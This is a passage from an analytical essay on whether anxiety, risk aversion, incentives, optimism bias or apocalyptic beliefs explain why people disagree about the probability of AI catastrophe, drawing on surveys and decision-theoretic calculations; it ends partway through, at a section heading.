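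Membership of these groups is also only a proxy for a high p(doom). The effective altruists in AE Studio's survey thought that global health and animal welfare were more promising causes than AI risk. They also predicted that other effective altruists would rate AI risk's promise at 4.43 out of 5 on average, when the actual average was 3.84. An alignment researcher may put the risk at 2% and think that is enough to justify a career, or may enjoy the technical problems. None of these surveys measured the temperament of sceptics such as LeCun and Pinker, so they can't show whether the two sides differ in temperament.

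Temperament may still be related to what alignment researchers believe. Berg and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the researchers' views on alignment from their personality and moral values, and it did better than chance. They name the most useful predictor for two of the views. How much a person valued liberty best predicted support for a pause in AI development, and self-control best predicted how promising a person found methods for controlling AI. Neither predictor involves anxiety. The study had about 125 people and dozens of possible links, so some of these patterns may be accidents.

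### Questionnaires that contain the answer

Studies of AI anxiety report much larger effects than studies of neuroticism, partly because questionnaires about fear of AI often include questions about what respondents believe AI will do.

In *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) asked 159 Americans about the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. Fear of this event had a correlation of 0.51 with expecting bad consequences from it, so the two shared about 26% of their variation. However, one of the statements measuring fear was about being concerned that AI will "surpass human intelligence and become uncontrollable". Anyone who thinks this is likely has a reason to agree, even if they are calm about everything else. Part of the correlation therefore comes from asking about similar beliefs twice.

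The overlap is larger in *The Social Anatomy of AI Anxiety* (Uğur and Dursun, 2025), a survey of 1,151 adults. It combined existing questionnaires into nine dimensions, including a fear of "cybernetic revolt", a fear of losing jobs to AI and "technoparanoia". The statistical model accounted for 51% of the variation in overall AI anxiety, compared with 8% in Clearer Thinking's model of concern about AI. Technoparanoia was one of the two strongest predictors. Uğur and Dursun conclude that AI anxiety is mainly psychological and owes little to demographics such as age. But much of the 51% seems to reflect a tendency for people who fear AI in one way to fear it in others. It doesn't show that a nervous disposition causes any of these fears.

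In *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026) studied 472 people in Serbia and found that those with negative attitudes to AI were more likely to see ChatGPT as an existential threat. The same caution applies here, since this is close to what one would expect if a person's attitude to AI includes their opinion of how dangerous it is.

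Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring anxiety with questions that don't mention AI, and belief with a question that doesn't mention fear. If someone says they often feel tense in everyday life and estimates a 10% chance of extinction by 2100, the two answers can be related, but neither implies the other.

Crude questionnaires can also hide a real link. Two questions can't measure a lasting trait precisely, and people's answers about AI vary from day to day. These random errors shrink the observed correlation. It is roughly the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. If the reliabilities are 0.6 for neuroticism and 0.75 for a belief about AI, a true correlation of 0.3 will show up as about 0.2. The real correlations may therefore be larger than the small ones in these surveys, but they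 are probably not strong.

### Beliefs that cause anxiety, and other explanations

Even if a well-designed survey found a clear correlation between trait anxiety and p(doom), the belief might have caused the anxiety, as it might for the residents below the dam. This could partly explain why AE Studio found more neuroticism in 2024 than the EA Survey did in 2018. AI systems became much more capable between the two surveys, and alignment researchers had more reason than most people to find that upsetting. But personality traits are fairly stable, and a large change in how a whole group describes itself would be surprising, so the differences between the questionnaires remain a simpler explanation. Neither survey followed the same people over time, so they can't show which explanation is right.

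Contact with AI may have a similar effect on the public. In Uğur and Dursun's survey, people who used AI scored slightly higher on general AI anxiety and technoparanoia than non-users. If fear of AI were purely a matter of temperament, we might expect users to be calmer, because fearful people would avoid it. Using AI may give people new reasons for concern, or people who are already concerned may try it to see what it can do.

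Something else may cause both the anxiety and the belief. Women tend to report more neuroticism than men. In Clearer Thinking's survey, being a woman and being spiritual were the only two characteristics with more than a negligible link to concern, although the link with being a woman was very modest. Women may be more concerned for reasons unrelated to anxiety, such as the use of AI to make fake sexual images. Neuroticism and concern would then have a small correlation in the survey even if neither affected the other. A general expectation that the world is ending could also cause both, although researchers who studied such beliefs controlled for neuroticism, according to PsyPost.

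Trust is a more promising candidate, and Stein and colleagues' results show how it could link neuroticism to attitudes to AI. Their more neurotic participants were much less agreeable (a correlation of −0.53), and agreeable participants liked AI more (0.22). If agreeableness were the only connection between neuroticism and attitudes to AI, the expected correlation would be the product of these two, −0.12. The actual figure was −0.07. Among people with similar scores on the other traits, the more neurotic ones had slightly more favourable attitudes to AI, though again the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Researchers who measured only neuroticism could easily mistake a lack of trust for anxiety.

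The way people answer questionnaires can create a correlation too. Some people tend to agree with negative statements, whether about themselves or about technology. While developing their questionnaire, Stein and colleagues found that negative wording accounted for about 21% of the variation the statements shared. A survey that asks people whether they agree that they are often tense and that AI is dangerous will pick up some of this habit.

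People choose whether to join a movement and whether to fill in its surveys. Effective altruism may attract anxious people because it discusses disasters, but it may also drive them away because many of its jobs depend on short grants. An organisation full of calm people might therefore have lost its anxious ones, much as Gowers nearly avoided the subject of AI.

Selection can also distort the link between anxiety and belief inside a group. For example, anxiety and a love of abstract argument might be unrelated in the general population, but each might lead people to join a forum about AI risk. Members who don't love abstract argument would then nearly all be anxious, since they would have had no other reason to join. If a love of abstract argument also led people to higher estimates of the risk, the anxious members would have lower estimates on average than the calm ones. Someone surveying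 the forum might then conclude that anxiety makes people less concerned, even though it had no effect on anyone's estimate.

Effective altruists score higher than the general population on enjoying difficult thinking, with an average of 4.35 out of 5 in the 2018 EA Survey. The survey's weak results on neuroticism and priorities may therefore not generalize, and they don't rule out an effect of anxiety on people who have never heard of the movement.

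### How large a difference in anxiety would be needed

Even if anxiety does raise estimates of AI risk, it may not raise them enough to explain the dispute. In a study that brought the two sides together, the sceptics typically put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, while the concerned group put it at 20%.

Percentages are awkward for this calculation because a move from 1% to 2% doubles the risk, while a move from 50% to 51% hardly changes it. Statisticians often use log-odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

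log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

An estimate of 20% has odds of 1 to 4 and log-odds of −1.39. An estimate of 0.12% has odds of about 1 to 832 and log-odds of −6.72. The gap is about 5.3 units, and each unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

The rest of the calculation depends on three assumptions, which are only illustrations:

1. Estimates have a standard deviation of 2 units. If the middle estimate were 5%, about two-thirds of people would then give an answer between 0.7% and 28%.
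2. The correlation between anxiety and the estimates, in log-odds, is 0.2. This is slightly more than the 0.19 for sadness and negative views of AI.
3. The whole correlation exists because anxiety raises estimates, and each step up in anxiety raises them by the same amount.

Under these assumptions, someone who is one standard deviation more anxious will have an estimate 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 units higher. For anxiety to explain a gap of 5.3 units, the concerned would have to be about 13 standard deviations more anxious than the sceptics. That is impossible in practice, since someone more anxious than 98% of people and someone calmer than 98% of people differ by only about four standard deviations.

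A difference of four standard deviations would shift an estimate by 1.6 units, enough to raise the sceptics' 0.12% to about 0.6% or lower the concerned group's 20% to about 5%. These are large changes for something as vague as p(doom), but most of the disagreement would remain. A difference as large as the one between young male effective altruists and other young men in the EA Survey would lower 20% to about 18%.

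Other assumptions give very different answers. The table shows how many standard deviations of anxiety would be needed to explain the whole gap.

| Correlation between anxiety and estimates | Estimates vary by 1 unit | Estimates vary by 2 units | Estimates vary by 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53 | 27 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 27 | 13 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 13 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 0.65 | 8 | 4.1 | 2.7 |

Anxiety could explain the gap only towards the bottom right of the table, where estimates vary enormously and the correlation is very high. The 0.65 figure is the correlation between anxiety about flying and the judged probability of bad events on a flight. That is a fear of one particular thing, and nobody has found a link that strong between general anxiety and beliefs about AI. The 0.4 figure is close to what Lu and colleagues found for fear and pessimism about one's own future. Even with that correlation,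 and estimates that vary by 3 units, the two sides would have to differ in anxiety about as much as the calmest and most anxious of a hundred people.

Small differences in anxiety might lead to large differences in p(doom) over time. A slightly nervous person might read an alarming article, look for more, join a forum and end up with a p(doom) of 50%, while a slightly calmer person stops after the first article. If this happened often, anxious people would have much higher estimates than calm people, and the correlation would be well above 0.2. The calculation already includes these slow effects if the correlation comes from people who have had time to go through them. A correlation from a survey of the public may not reflect them, because most of the public has never studied the arguments.

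The calculation also suggests that researchers who select people for having very high or very low estimates will probably find some difference in anxiety between the two groups. With the original assumptions, a gap of 5.3 units is about 2.7 standard deviations of the estimates. Multiplying this by the correlation of 0.2 gives an expected difference in anxiety of about half a standard deviation, which is noticeable. The concerned person would be the more anxious one in about 65 of every 100 randomly chosen pairs, and a newspaper could truthfully report that people who fear AI are more anxious than people who don't. But half a standard deviation of anxiety would account for only about 0.2 of the 5.3 units, or 4% of the gap.

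## Caution in choosing is different from a high estimate

Two people who agree on the chance of an AI catastrophe can still disagree about whether to halt AI development. They may differ in risk aversion, how bad they think the catastrophe would be, what they would give up to avoid it, or how much they expect a precaution to help. Anxiety could affect any of these without changing a person's p(doom). A listener may therefore be wrong to assume that the person who wants to halt development puts the risk higher.

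### When a precaution is worth its cost

People who use weather forecasts face a simpler version of the same choice. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) describes a user who can either pay a cost C for protection or risk a loss L. If the protection works completely, buying it saves money on average when the probability of bad weather is greater than C/L. Among people who all believe a forecast of a 10% chance of rain, those whose protection costs less than a tenth of the possible loss should buy it, and the others should take the risk.

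Most precautions remove only part of a risk. If a precaution removes a fraction r of the chance p, the expected loss falls from pL to (1 − r)pL, a saving of rpL. The precaution is worth taking when this saving is greater than C, or:

p > C/(rL)

Suppose that Anna, Ben and Carla all put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. They are considering a ten-year delay in AI development, which they all think would remove 40% of the risk. Anna counts the loss of humanity and its future as 1,000 units and the harm from the delay as 10. Ben agrees about the loss but expects AI to cure diseases that would kill many people during the delay, so he puts the harm from the delay at 40. Carla agrees with Anna about the harm from the delay but counts only people alive today, so for her the loss is 200.

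| | Cost of delay | Loss | Delay is worthwhile above | Choice at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 1,000 | 2.5% | Delay |
| Ben | 40 | 1,000 | 10% | Don't delay |
| Carla | 10 | 200 | 12.5% | Don't delay |

Someone who guessed their estimates from their choices would probably think Anna's was the highest. She may also be the most anxious, but that doesn't follow from the table.

They could disagree about r as well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an AI laboratory that can pause to do safety research but stays exposed to existing dangers while it waits. Another month of delay is worthwhile if the research removes more risk than the waiting adds. In one example, a pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, which makes r about 0.47. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a superintelligent AI could reduce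 other existential risks, such as those from synthetic biology, so waiting can leave people exposed to those risks for longer. If they are larger than the risk from AI, delay will tend to make a catastrophe of some kind more likely, and a cautious person could oppose it for that reason.

Governments that accept the same danger may also act differently. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states competing to build superintelligence. Both may accept that a race will probably end in catastrophe and still race, if each fears the other's lead more than the catastrophe.

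Risk aversion can matter even more than the differences between Anna, Ben and Carla. Growiec and Prettner imagine a planner who can have economic growth of 30% a year in return for some chance of immediate extinction, and who discounts future welfare at 3% a year. They describe the planner's risk aversion with a number that also determines how quickly extra wealth loses its value. With a risk aversion of 1, the planner accepts a chance of extinction of up to 45%. At 1.5 the limit is 0.28%, and at 2 it is about 0.001%. (The paper's text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but its table has a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

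Growiec and Prettner chose these values to cover the range that earlier studies had estimated from people's behaviour. Two planners with a p(doom) of 5% could therefore make opposite choices even though both had fairly ordinary attitudes to risk. The exact limits are less reliable, because economists estimate risk aversion from choices about money and consumption. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that it is unclear whether the same number should apply to a gamble with human extinction.

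### The precautionary principle and the cost of waiting

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting when the evidence of a danger is incomplete. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require people who want to introduce a risky technology to show first that it is safe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) attributes such a demand to supporters of an indefinite moratorium on AI, who ask whether it would be "wildly irresponsible" to expose humanity to even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation.

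Bostrom replies that the benefits people would forgo are losses too. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and a superintelligent AI might prevent most of those deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left to live, or 1,400 if superintelligence succeeds and keeps their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when:

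(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The limit depends heavily on how much life people stand to gain. If success would give them 60 years instead of 40, the limit falls to 33%.

The 97% figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but few people who want a delay want it to last forever. Bostrom also calculates how long it is best to wait while safety research reduces the risk. In most cases the best delay is no more than a few years, though it is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. Risk aversion also lengthens it. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

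Bostrom's argument also gives people of different ages reasons to disagree. An 80-year-old and a 25-year-old may both put the risk at 5%, but the 80-year-old is much more likely to die during a ten-year delay. If both care mainly about their own survival, the 80-year-old has more reason to want AI soon. A survey might therefore find that older people were less cautious about AI, even if age had no effect on their estimates or their anxiety.

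In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations and measures people's well-being instead of asking what they want. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000, although he cites no survey. He also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A person could accept all three objections and still have a low p(doom).

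Bostrom is right that delaying AI would cause some losses, and a version of the precautionary principle that ignores them can't help people decide which of two dangers to avoid. But his argument doesn't show that the losses are large enough to rule out a delay. That depends on how soon AI would bring the benefits, how many of them people could get in other ways, and whose losses count.

### False alarms and "over-cautious" people

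A person who often reacts to dangers that turn out not to exist may be following a sensible policy. Nesse (2018) argues in *The smoke detector principle* that evolution has made anxiety work rather like a smoke detector. People put up with alarms set off by burnt toast because they could die if the detector missed a real fire. Similarly, anxiety that is sensitive enough to make people react in time to a real threat may often arise when there is none.

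Nesse's example is a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and the harm from an attack is equivalent to losing 10,000. If running gives complete protection, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Suppose someone hears 100 noises, each with a 2% chance of being a lion. Running every time uses 10,000 calories and prevents two attacks on average, saving 20,000. This policy is good even though, on average, 98 of the 100 escapes are unnecessary.

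A person can guard against a lion without believing that one is likely. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, separate cautious choices from distorted beliefs in an experiment with 670 people. Participants guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue. They knew that red had a one-in-three chance, and each received a private hint that was right 60% of the time. A hint of red should raise the probability of red to about 43%, so blue is still the better guess if both mistakes cost the same. In some sessions, however, wrongly guessing blue cost twice as much as wrongly guessing red. Red was then the better guess after a red hint, because its probability only had to be above a third.

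Doubling the penalty for that one mistake raised the share of red guesses from 16.9% to 58.8%. Participants gave guesses rather than probabilities, so some may also have come to think red was more likely. But the larger penalty gave them no reason to think so, and it was enough to make red the better guess for anyone with a hint that pointed to red.

The smoke detector principle supports precautions whose burden is small compared with the disaster they prevent. Extra safety tests for an AI system may be a small burden, like running from a noise, but a halt of several decades would be a much larger one. We also can't use the principle to show that a particular alarm is reasonable, because a useless detector that goes off at random produces many false alarms too. Nobody can build up a record of how often warnings of human extinction are correct, the way someone who hears noises in the bush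 every day can learn how often they come from lions.

A person can therefore be over-cautious by different standards. One is accuracy, by which they are over-cautious if their estimate is higher than the evidence supports. The concerned and the sceptics disagree about whether this is true of high estimates of AI risk. Another standard is the person's own values. Anna's limit is 2.5%, so she would be over-cautious by her own values if she supported the delay with an estimate of 1%. Ben might also call her over-cautious at 5%, but he would be judging her by his view of how bad the delay would be.

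A third standard is what most people do. People differ in how much evidence they need before accepting that a threat is present, and according to *Adaptive function and correlates of anxiety during a pandemic*, those who need less are more anxious. But the usual level of caution isn't always the best, and it's possible to have too little. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* cites evidence that people who are not very prone to anxiety have worse long-term survival than people in the middle of the range, partly because they have more accidents in early adulthood.

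Caution can also be excessive because it harms the cautious person. *The evolution of personality disorders* points out that clinicians and evolutionary biologists mean different things by "excess", since a useful alarm system can still cause a great deal of misery. Someone who can't sleep because of AI may need help with the anxiety whatever the risk turns out to be. Treating that anxiety doesn't show that the person's p(doom) is too high.

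### How caution can get into the number

Anna, Ben and Carla keep their estimates separate from their choices. This is hard to do in public because publishing a number is also a choice. According to *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018), a forecast is a range of possible values with a probability for each, and which one to report depends on the consequences of being wrong. If an AI researcher thinks that too low a p(doom) would make the public complacent, while too high a figure would only be embarrassing, they have a reason to give a number from the upper part of the range.

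Suppose that each point of underestimation costs k times as much as a point of overestimation, and let q be the probability that the true risk is below the reported figure. Raising the report slightly makes the error worse with probability q, at a cost of 1 per point. It makes the error smaller with probability 1 − q, which saves k per point. The researcher should keep raising the report until the two balance:

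q = k(1 − q), so q = k/(1 + k)

The best report is therefore the k/(1 + k) quantile of the researcher's beliefs, meaning the value with that share of their belief below it. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues give the equivalent result for people deciding how much protection to buy against bad weather.

For example, someone might think the risk is between 0.1% and 10%, with their belief spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 0.1% to 1% is as likely as 1% to 10%. If underestimating and overestimating are equally bad, k is 1 and the best report is the median, 1%. If underestimating is nine times as bad, the best report is the 0.9 quantile, about 6.3%. A sceptic who worries that exaggerated fears will lead to bad laws might instead consider overestimating nine times as bad. With the same beliefs and a k of one-ninth, that person would report about 0.16%.

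The highest of these reports is 40 times the lowest. They differ by about 3.7 in log-odds, while the concerned and the sceptics differ by 5.3. Weighing the errors differently could therefore produce a large disagreement between people with identical beliefs, but only if those beliefs are very uncertain. Someone who is sure that the risk is between 4% and 6% can't report anything far from 5% without going outside that range. Nobody seems to have measured how bad the two sides consider each error, so the values of k are only illustrations.

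Adjusting the number in this way can lead people to count the same worry twice. The rule for precautions should use the average of a person's beliefs, which is about 2.1% in this example. That is below Anna's limit of 2.5%, so she should oppose the delay. If she hears only the cautious report of 6.3%, she will support it. The seriousness of a catastrophe will then have affected her decision twice, through the reported probability and through her estimate of the loss.

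Professional forecasters sometimes let the severity of an outcome affect how likely they say it is. In *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) asked 363 weather forecasters and scientists in Southeast Asia to issue warnings on a grid with separate scales for likelihood and severity. Participants had the numerical probability of each event and could express its severity on the other scale, but they still tended to choose a higher likelihood category when the impact was severe.

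The results varied by country. The effect appeared in the Philippines but not Indonesia in a pilot study, and in Indonesia and Vietnam but not the Philippines or Malaysia in the main study. However, when the researchers used participants' own ratings of severity, they found the pattern in every country. Liefgreen and colleagues had predicted the effect because failing to warn people of a disaster does so much harm. The participants knew the probability and only had to put it into a category. The same habit could influence a p(doom) more, because nobody supplies the number in advance.

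Such a habit may be less useful in a large group. *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups* reports simulations in which individuals and small cooperative groups did better with a bias towards avoiding the more harmful error. Large cooperative groups did best with almost no bias, because they could detect most real threats without it. People arguing about AI don't always cooperate, but those who want to learn from one another's estimates have a similar reason to leave caution out of them.

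### Whether a catastrophe will happen and whether it could

People may also give different numbers because they are answering different questions. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) proposes two measures to use alongside probability. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't, so it measures how far the evidence leaves the event possible.

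Lohn's example is a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have one. Plausibility is 4/6, because all three hidden sides might have stars too. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides are like the visible ones would put the probability at 1/3. All three answers are reasonable, and Belief and Plausibility differ because half the die is hidden.

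Lohn applies this to estimates of 0.1% from sceptics and 25% from the concerned. Each person's view has three parts that add up to 1: evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. The probability is the evidence for a catastrophe divided by the sum of the evidence for and against it.

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
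| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | about 50% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | about 99.9% |

In this invented case, the two groups find the evidence for a catastrophe equally weak. Their probabilities differ by a factor of 250 because the sceptics think they have good evidence against a catastrophe, while the concerned think almost nobody knows anything. Lohn doubts that this describes the real groups, whose arguments suggest that they also disagree about the evidence for a catastrophe. But single percentages aren't enough to rule it out.

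The distinction suggests another way temperament could affect p(doom). A person who finds uncertainty hard to bear might focus on the fact that a catastrophe could happen and give a figure closer to Plausibility, while a calmer person might notice that nobody has shown it will happen and give a figure closer to Belief. Researchers could test this by asking both people all three questions. If their answers about the evidence matched and only their probabilities differed, they would be disagreeing about how to account for ignorance when giving a probability.

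Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side. These answers would still be personal judgements, and people have less practice giving them. Experts' answers are also hard to combine, because the available methods can give different and sometimes paradoxical results. Belief and Plausibility don't settle what to do, either. In Lohn's example, the concerned have a Belief of 0.05% and a Plausibility of 99.9%, and Anna's limit of 2.5% lies between them, so she would still have to decide how much weight to give to what nobody knows.

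## Motives and biases other than anxiety, on both sides

People in the AI dispute also give psychological explanations other than anxiety for each other's views. Sceptics accuse the concerned of wanting attention or regulation that benefits them. The concerned accuse sceptics of protecting their income, or of refusing to think about something frightening. Many of these accusations are of motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. People who do this believe what they say, whereas someone who exaggerates a danger to attract investors may not.

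### Money and careers

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in September 2026 that there was "a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday. According to *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (Hong, 2026), he also suggested that the AI leaders who warn of one have hidden motives. But Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, so Huang has a financial motive to dismiss the risk. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) notes that LeCun's company is worth $3 billion.

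Academics who study AI also depend on the field for their careers, and they tend to see it more favourably than the public does. Brauner and colleagues asked both groups about an AI that can optimise itself. On a scale from −100 to +100, the academics rated its benefit at 58 and its risk at 30, while the public rated them at 12 and 43. A career stake could explain this difference, but so could expertise, or the tendency of people who like a technology to study it. The academics also saw more risk than the public in an AI that controls which messages people receive (65 compared with 56), which we would not expect if they simply wanted to defend AI.

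Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain and the online education company Coursera, has made the case that the concerned have incentives of their own. In a letter of October 2024, The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he listed several reasons to spread fear of AI:

- Companies that train large models can push governments to burden their competitors, including those that release their models openly.
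- Entrepreneurs can attract investors, because a technology powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot.
- Frightening claims are a cheap way to get attention.
- A company or legislator can play the saviour by promising to be the safe one.
- New rules create customers for businesses that help AI companies comply with them.

Ng's letter also described how a belief might become more extreme. He had seen people make mild statements about the dangers of AI, receive praise or attention, and become more alarmist. After this happens a few times, a wish to stay consistent with their earlier statements can push them further in that direction. This account rests on Ng's own observations. He added that the motives of any particular person are hard to guess, and that he prefers to argue about policies on their merits. He also declared his loyalty to the AI community and to open-source software.

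By September 2026 Ng was less reserved, telling Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, connects his remarks to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who accused the company of gambling with people's lives. The researcher's post reached 150 million views. Ng saw the wave of warnings that followed as a campaign, but Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, had found that people were imitating one another rather than coordinating.

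Alexander, who is himself concerned about AI risk, gives three kinds of evidence against the money explanation. First, people without a stake in AI companies are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Second, Amodei was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Third, some people have given up money to issue warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

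This is good evidence that money doesn't explain concern in general. It is weaker evidence against Ng's other incentives, because someone who gives up shares may gain attention and praise. Alexander also claims that company staff are no more worried than academics, but showing this would require asking both groups the same question. The survey also counts against the simplest financial explanation for scepticism, because most of the researchers in it gave the catastrophe a substantial chance even though their careers depend on AI.

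A financial motive to dislike AI does not reliably lead people to fear extinction. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of faculty and students at Boston University with differing views on AI, argue that incentives mislead AI's critics as well as its developers. Writers, artists and academics whose work AI threatens have reason to accept weak arguments against it. But many of those arguments are that AI is unreliable and overrated, and a person who believes that will probably have a low p(doom).

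### Optimism bias

Optimism bias is a tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence supports. If most people have it, sceptics may be underestimating the risks of AI in the same way that they underestimate the risks to their own health.

Much of the evidence comes from a method that the psychologist Neil Weinstein introduced and Lu and colleagues used, in which participants compare their own chances with those of people like them. They usually answer on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). Since the average person's risk is by definition average, the answers should average zero. For bad events, the average is usually below zero.

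Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, explain how people with no bias could produce the same result. Suppose that 6% of a population will get lung cancer and that everyone knows their own future. The 6% answer +3, and the other 94% answer −1, because their risk is a little below average. The average answer is:

0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

A researcher would conclude that these people were optimistic, even though none of them has made a mistake. The answers would average zero only if those who will get cancer chose a number more than 15 times as far from zero as everyone else's, and the scale stops at 3. The same problem could explain some of the optimism about bad events that Lu and colleagues found.

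If the scale is responsible, people should also appear pessimistic about rare good events, because most of them won't experience those either, whereas real optimists should still expect them. Harris and colleagues ran five studies that controlled for the statistical problems and found no optimism. In two of the studies, people overestimated the likelihood of severe outcomes compared with neutral ones.

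Tali Sharot and other researchers developed a different test, in which participants estimate their chance of a bad event, learn how common it really is, and then estimate again. In *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, healthy participants changed their estimates by an average of 12.5 points when the news was better than expected and by 8 points when it was worse. Participants with depression showed no clear difference between the two. This fits the idea that healthy people give too much weight to good news, but for positive events, the healthy participants responded equally to good and bad news. However, *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017) reports a bias for positive events too.

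Critics have looked for the same pattern with neutral events, where wishful thinking can't be the cause. Burton, Shah, Harris and Hahn reported that people respond unevenly to information about these events too, which suggested that the method was producing the bias. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, then tested 100 people with events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks and found no such pattern, though they had not preregistered the study. The dispute is still open, and both camps are defending positions they have already published, so a wish to be proved right could also affect research on bias.

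Even if optimism bias is real, it may do little to lower people's estimates of the risk of human extinction, because it may apply only to their own lives. *Chinese anticipate their country's future to be as bright* reports that people in the United States, Canada, France, Britain and Turkey tend to be optimistic about their own future but pessimistic about their country's. *Public perceptions of health and economic impacts during COVID-19* reports a survey of Americans, Britons and Germans during the pandemic, in which 66% of participants thought they had suffered less economically than their country had, but only 15.9% thought their country had suffered less than the world.

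Climate change is a closer comparison. In *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, Kube, Huhn and Menzel (2025) asked participants for estimates about 20 harmful consequences of climate change, then let them revise these after seeing scientific projections. Among 109 people in Germany, 43% responded more to good news and 48% more to bad news. In a second study, with about 600 people, the bias towards good news was only 0.16 standard deviations. If estimates of AI risk work the same way, optimism bias probably contributes only slightly to scepticism.

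A sense of danger can also remove optimism bias. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* (Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues, 2025) compared 58 people in France tested before or after the pandemic with 65 tested during it. The pandemic group responded less to good news about their own future, and the usual bias disappeared. It had returned by June 2022. People who spend their working lives discussing AI catastrophe might lose the bias similarly. That wouldn't necessarily make them less accurate, because a model of rational updating described the pandemic group best.

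### Expecting the end of the world

Some sceptics compare concern about AI to religious prophecies of doom. On this view, people who worry about AI already expected the world to end, and AI is just the latest way they think it will happen.

Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, provide the best evidence on how such expectations relate to judgements of risk. After six pilot studies with 2,079 people, they surveyed 1,409 American adults: Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. About a third believed the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers measured five dimensions of belief:

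- how soon the end will come;
- how far humans will cause it;
- how far God or another supernatural force will cause it;
- how much personal control the respondent has over it;
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad.

Participants then answered questions about one randomly assigned kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. They rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it, such as martial law or spending 10% of the country's GDP.

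People who thought the end of the world was near, or that humans would cause it, saw the risks as more severe. Those who thought God would cause it were less willing to support extreme action. People who expected the end to be good tolerated more risk but also supported more extreme action, which the researchers could not explain. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), beliefs about the end of the world accounted for roughly 15% of the variation in perceived severity and 16% of the variation in tolerance. Petrova (2026) writes in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that the link between these beliefs and responses to risk remained after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism and conspiratorial thinking.

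The 15% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39, twice the size of the link between sadness and negative views of AI. Some of this correlation is nearly circular, because a person who thinks humans will soon destroy the world can hardly regard nuclear war, pandemics and AI as minor problems. Fear of AI may also have convinced some people that the world will end soon.

The results are less specific about AI. The technological category combined AI with disinformation, and if the five groups were equal in size, only about 280 people answered questions about it. They rated severity rather than probability. But Billet told DW, in *American apocalypse* (2026), that people who expect the world to end in their lifetime see risks such as AI as more severe and want costly action to stop them.

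Most people concerned about AI risk think that humans could cause the catastrophe and could prevent it. Sceptics who compare them to believers in prophecy usually give this too little weight. In Billet and colleagues' survey, people who believed more strongly in a divinely controlled end tended to support prevention less, so a believer waiting for prophecy to come true is a poor model for someone campaigning to slow AI development.

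### Avoiding a frightening thought, and feeling important

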